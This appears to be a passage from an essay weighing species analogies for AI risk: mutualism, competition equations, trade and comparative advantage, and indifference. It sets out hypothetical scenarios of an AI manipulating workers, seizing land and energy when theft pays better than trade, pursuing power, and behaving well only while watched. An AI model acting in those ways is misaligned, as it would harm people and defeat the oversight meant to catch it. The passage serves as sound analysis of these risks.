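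In 2026 nobody has a supply chain like that. Some parts of the existing one need few workers. Driverless trucks carry ore at some large mines, and robots move silicon wafers around chip factories. But technicians keep the trucks and robots running. The most advanced chips also require lithography machines with more than 100,000 parts, which the Dutch company ASML assembles from the products of thousands of suppliers. Construction crews and electricians build the data centers, and utility workers maintain the power plants and lines that supply them. Robots do some tasks well, but none could take over from all these people when something unexpected breaks.

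Richards and colleagues expected robotics to lag behind AI because software can be copied almost instantly and robots can't. That is still a good reason to expect a delay, though AI could shorten the delay by designing better robots and writing the software that controls them. Richards and colleagues call each major step toward automation a natural checkpoint at which people could intervene. But a checkpoint works only if someone is willing to stop there, even though every step will be profitable for whoever takes it.

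An AI could also be dangerous before full automation, because an AI that still needs people doesn't need all of them. If it needed 50 million workers to maintain its supply of chips and electricity, that dependence would not protect the other 99.4% or so of the world's population.

The workers also wouldn't have to know whom they were working for. Richards and colleagues consider that an AI might manipulate people into building power plants for it, and they recommend training people to recognize manipulation, as companies do with fraudulent emails. This training would help against lies but would do little against an AI that paid people honestly to build a power plant, since people already do that work for money.

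An AI's dependence on humans also restrains it only if it understands that dependence and cares about its own survival. A badly designed program in control of nuclear weapons might start a war that destroyed the data center it ran on. Richards and colleagues think such flawed systems are more likely than superintelligent ones to cause mass death, and they mention the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which follows fixed instructions. This example fits poorly with their argument from mutualism, which assumes an AI clever enough to know what it needs.

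Our importance to AI has been compared with the importance of oxygen-producing plants to us. But people have cleared about a third of the world's forests since the end of the last ice age, even though we depended on plants throughout. We kept the plants we wanted, mostly wheat, rice and other crops, and bred them to suit us.

### When one partner stops needing the other

Mutualism is common in nature, but it lasts only as long as both sides gain from it. Peas and beans house bacteria in small swellings on their roots, where the bacteria supply nitrogen and the plant supplies sugar. When a farmer adds plenty of nitrogen fertilizer, the plant forms fewer swellings because it can get nitrogen from the soil with less energy.

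People and horses had a similar arrangement. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920, and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors, trucks and cars had taken over most of their work. Farmers stopped breeding horses and sent many to slaughter, though nobody had set out to get rid of them. Horses survive today largely because people enjoy riding them and watching them race, and it would be rash to assume that an AI would enjoy having humans around in the same way.

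Richards and colleagues are therefore right about the present, but how long their conclusion holds depends on progress in robotics. Mutualism could last much longer if people designed AI systems to value human welfare for its own sake. But then the designers would be protecting us, and the example of mutualism in nature would give us no further reason to expect to survive.

### Competition in two equations

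Biologists often describe competition between two species with a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who developed them in the early twentieth century:

growth of species 1 = r₁ × N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − a × N₂) / K₁

growth of species 2 = r₂ × N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − b × N₁) / K₂

N is the size of each population, and r is how fast it grows when there is plenty of room. K is the carrying capacity, the number its surroundings can support without the other species. The competition coefficient a is how many places each member of species 2 takes from species 1, and b is how many each member of species 1 takes from species 2.

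Suppose both carrying capacities are 100 and both coefficients are 0.5. Species 1 stops growing when N₁ + 0.5 × N₂ = 100, and species 2 stops when N₂ + 0.5 × N₁ = 100. The two populations end up equal, so 1.5 × N = 100, and each settles near 67. Together they number about 133, more than either could reach alone, because they use partly different resources.

Suppose a rises to 1.5 while b stays at 0.5. As species 2 nears 100 members, it takes up the equivalent of nearly 150 of species 1's places. Species 1 has only 100, so it shrinks until it disappears. This happens even if species 1 has a head start, because 100 members of species 1 take only 50 places from species 2, which leaves species 2 room to grow.

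| Places each member of species 2 takes from species 1 (a) | Places each member of species 1 takes from species 2 (b) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both settle near 67 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | Species 1 disappears and species 2 reaches 100 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | One disappears, usually the one that starts with fewer members |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | Both reach 200 |

The last row describes mutualism, because a negative coefficient means each species lets the other reach a larger population. If a then rises from −0.5 to 1.5, perhaps because species 2 has found another way to get what species 1 provided, species 2 becomes a competitor that drives species 1 extinct.

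Weak competition can also eliminate a species if its competitor is numerous enough. If species 2 has a carrying capacity of 1,000, it can eliminate species 1 with a competition coefficient of only 0.2, because it would take up 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 places and species 1 has only 100.

Neither equation has a term for intelligence or hostility. Intelligence matters only if it changes one of the other terms, for example by helping a species gather food that both species eat. Species 1 can also die out without being attacked. Something like this may have happened to the Neanderthals, who disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe. Theirs is the closest real case we have of two highly intelligent species meeting. Competition is one explanation for their disappearance, but researchers also suggest that their population was already too small, that the climate changed,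 or that they interbred with modern humans.

Nobody can yet fill in the terms of the equations with humans as species 1 and AI as species 2. N₂ could count running copies, sets of weights or chips, and each would give a different answer. An animal population grows because its members have offspring, so r is a property of the animals. The number of AI systems grows because people pay for more of them, and it would fall quickly if they stopped. AI's carrying capacity is whatever people choose to build, and would be close to zero without us. The coefficient a might even be negative, if AI helps farmers grow more food.

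If AI systems ever controlled their own supplies, we could begin to estimate how strongly they compete with humans for land. Suppose a data center that uses one gigawatt runs on about 100 square kilometers of solar panels, and that the panels replace farmland. The world's cropland feeds roughly five people per hectare, and 100 square kilometers is 10,000 hectares, so each data center would take land that feeds about 50,000 people. Covering all the world's cropland would take about 150,000 of these data centers. That is far more than anyone now plans to build, and panels can go in deserts instead. For the equations to apply to AI, "competition" would have to mean a measurable effect of this kind, such as the number of people each additional data center leaves without food.

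### Would AI trade with us?

Even if an AI didn't need us, it might find us worth trading with. People often object that we don't trade with ants, but Grace (2023) argues that ants could do many things we would gladly pay for, such as cleaning inside pipes or looking for leaks underground. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar. For perhaps $5 a day, it could keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

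We don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or promise them anything in return. If we could, we might offer them a plate of honey in the garden to leave the house. AI systems can talk to us, so this obstacle won't prevent trade between humans and AI. Grace admits that ants can do things we can't, while AI systems may eventually do everything we can, which would give them less reason to trade with us. But she doubts that this will happen as soon as they become powerful, and she points out that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way.

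Economists have a stronger argument for trade, David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which applies even when one side is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or draw 100 designs in a day, while a person can write 4 reports or draw 1 design. In the time it takes to draw one design, the person could write 4 reports, but the AI could write only 1. If the person writes 4 reports and swaps them for 2 of the AI's designs, the person ends up with 2 designs instead of 1. The AI could have written 2 reports in the time it spent on those designs, but it receives 4, so it gains 2 reports.

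Ricardo's principle compares trading with not trading, and leaves out theft. Suppose trade lets the AI write 2 more reports a day, but taking the land, food and electricity that support the person would let it write 10 more. If the AI lost only that day's trade when a theft failed, theft would yield more reports on average than trade whenever its chance of success was above 20%.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* makes the same argument with a more extreme example, in which the AI can make 500 cat videos with the energy a person uses to make one. If the person makes 100 a day and only one day is left, the AI would try to take the energy even if its chance of succeeding were one in 50,000. Trade protects the weaker side if something already prevents theft, such as enforceable laws or an AI that doesn't want to steal.

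Even without theft, human wages could in principle fall below the cost of living. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that Ricardo's law doesn't guarantee that horses will stay out of glue factories once cars arrive. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something, but their work was no longer worth what it cost to feed them. Unlike horses, people own land and shares, vote, and can buy one another's work. These advantages are worth a lot as long as they are respected by AI systems and the people who control those systems.

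### Indifference and avoidance

Most pairs of species neither trade nor compete. Nearly everyone ignores plankton, for example. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but swimming somewhere else is easier than exterminating jellyfish. Extermination would be a tiny share of all relations between pairs of species, so a powerful AI might be far more likely to ignore or avoid us than to exterminate us.

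It is hard to decide which pairs of species to count. Two species picked at random usually have nothing to do with each other, mostly because they live in different places or eat different things. Animals that lived where people wanted to live are a better comparison. Most of the largest land animals of Australia and the Americas died out within thousands of years of humans arriving, although a changing climate may have contributed. AI systems already use our electricity, computers and money, so they are much less separate from us than a random species is from another.

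People have driven many species extinct without disliking them, or even knowing they were there, by draining marshes or clearing forests for other reasons. An AI that was indifferent to humans could drive us extinct in the same way if it had a use for the land.

We have more reason to hope that humans and an AI would avoid each other if each could hurt the other and had somewhere else to go. More capability could make avoidance easier for an AI, since it might find energy we don't use, but it could also make getting rid of us easier. Which effect would be larger depends on the AI's goals and what we can do to it, and we can't infer that from the number of jellyfish.

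### Which conclusions need the comparison?

Some claims about AI and extinction would lose all their support without the comparison to species, while others would lose only an illustration.

| Claim | What it loses without the comparison |
|---|---|
| AI will exterminate us because superior species do that | Everything, and it isn't true of species in general |
| AI will cooperate with us or ignore us because most species do | Everything |
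| AI will want to survive because living things do | Everything, though there is another argument for the same conclusion |
| AI that seeks power for its goals could take control from us | An example of how much power intelligence can bring |
| AI can't afford to lose us yet | Nothing, because it rests on facts about mines, factories and power plants |

The other argument for a wish to survive is Hendrycks's point about systems that have goals and could be switched off. Carlsmith bases his whole case on similar reasoning. An agent that makes plans and understands the world will usually find that more power helps it carry out its plans. He contrasts such an agent with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or to stop anyone from cleaning it up. The argument would apply to any sufficiently capable planner, including an artificial one with no ancestors, offspring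 or niche.

In Carlsmith's argument, the comparison serves as evidence that the stakes are high. Humans are our one example of minds that could plan, cooperate and invent far better than anything before them, and they changed the planet within a few thousand years. That is a reason to take the arrival of another such mind seriously. Ngo makes this point with an analogy from Russell. If we received a message from space that aliens would land within a century, we should prepare for them even if we doubted the message and didn't know whether they were hostile.

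The gorilla example can't show whether AI systems will want power, because human ambition has a history that AI doesn't share. Testing AI systems provides better evidence. Developers can put a system in a situation where taking power would help it finish a task, watch what it does, and train it differently if they don't like the result. The ancestors of gorillas had no way to test the ancestors of humans like this. The test isn't perfect, though, because a system might behave well only while someone is watching.
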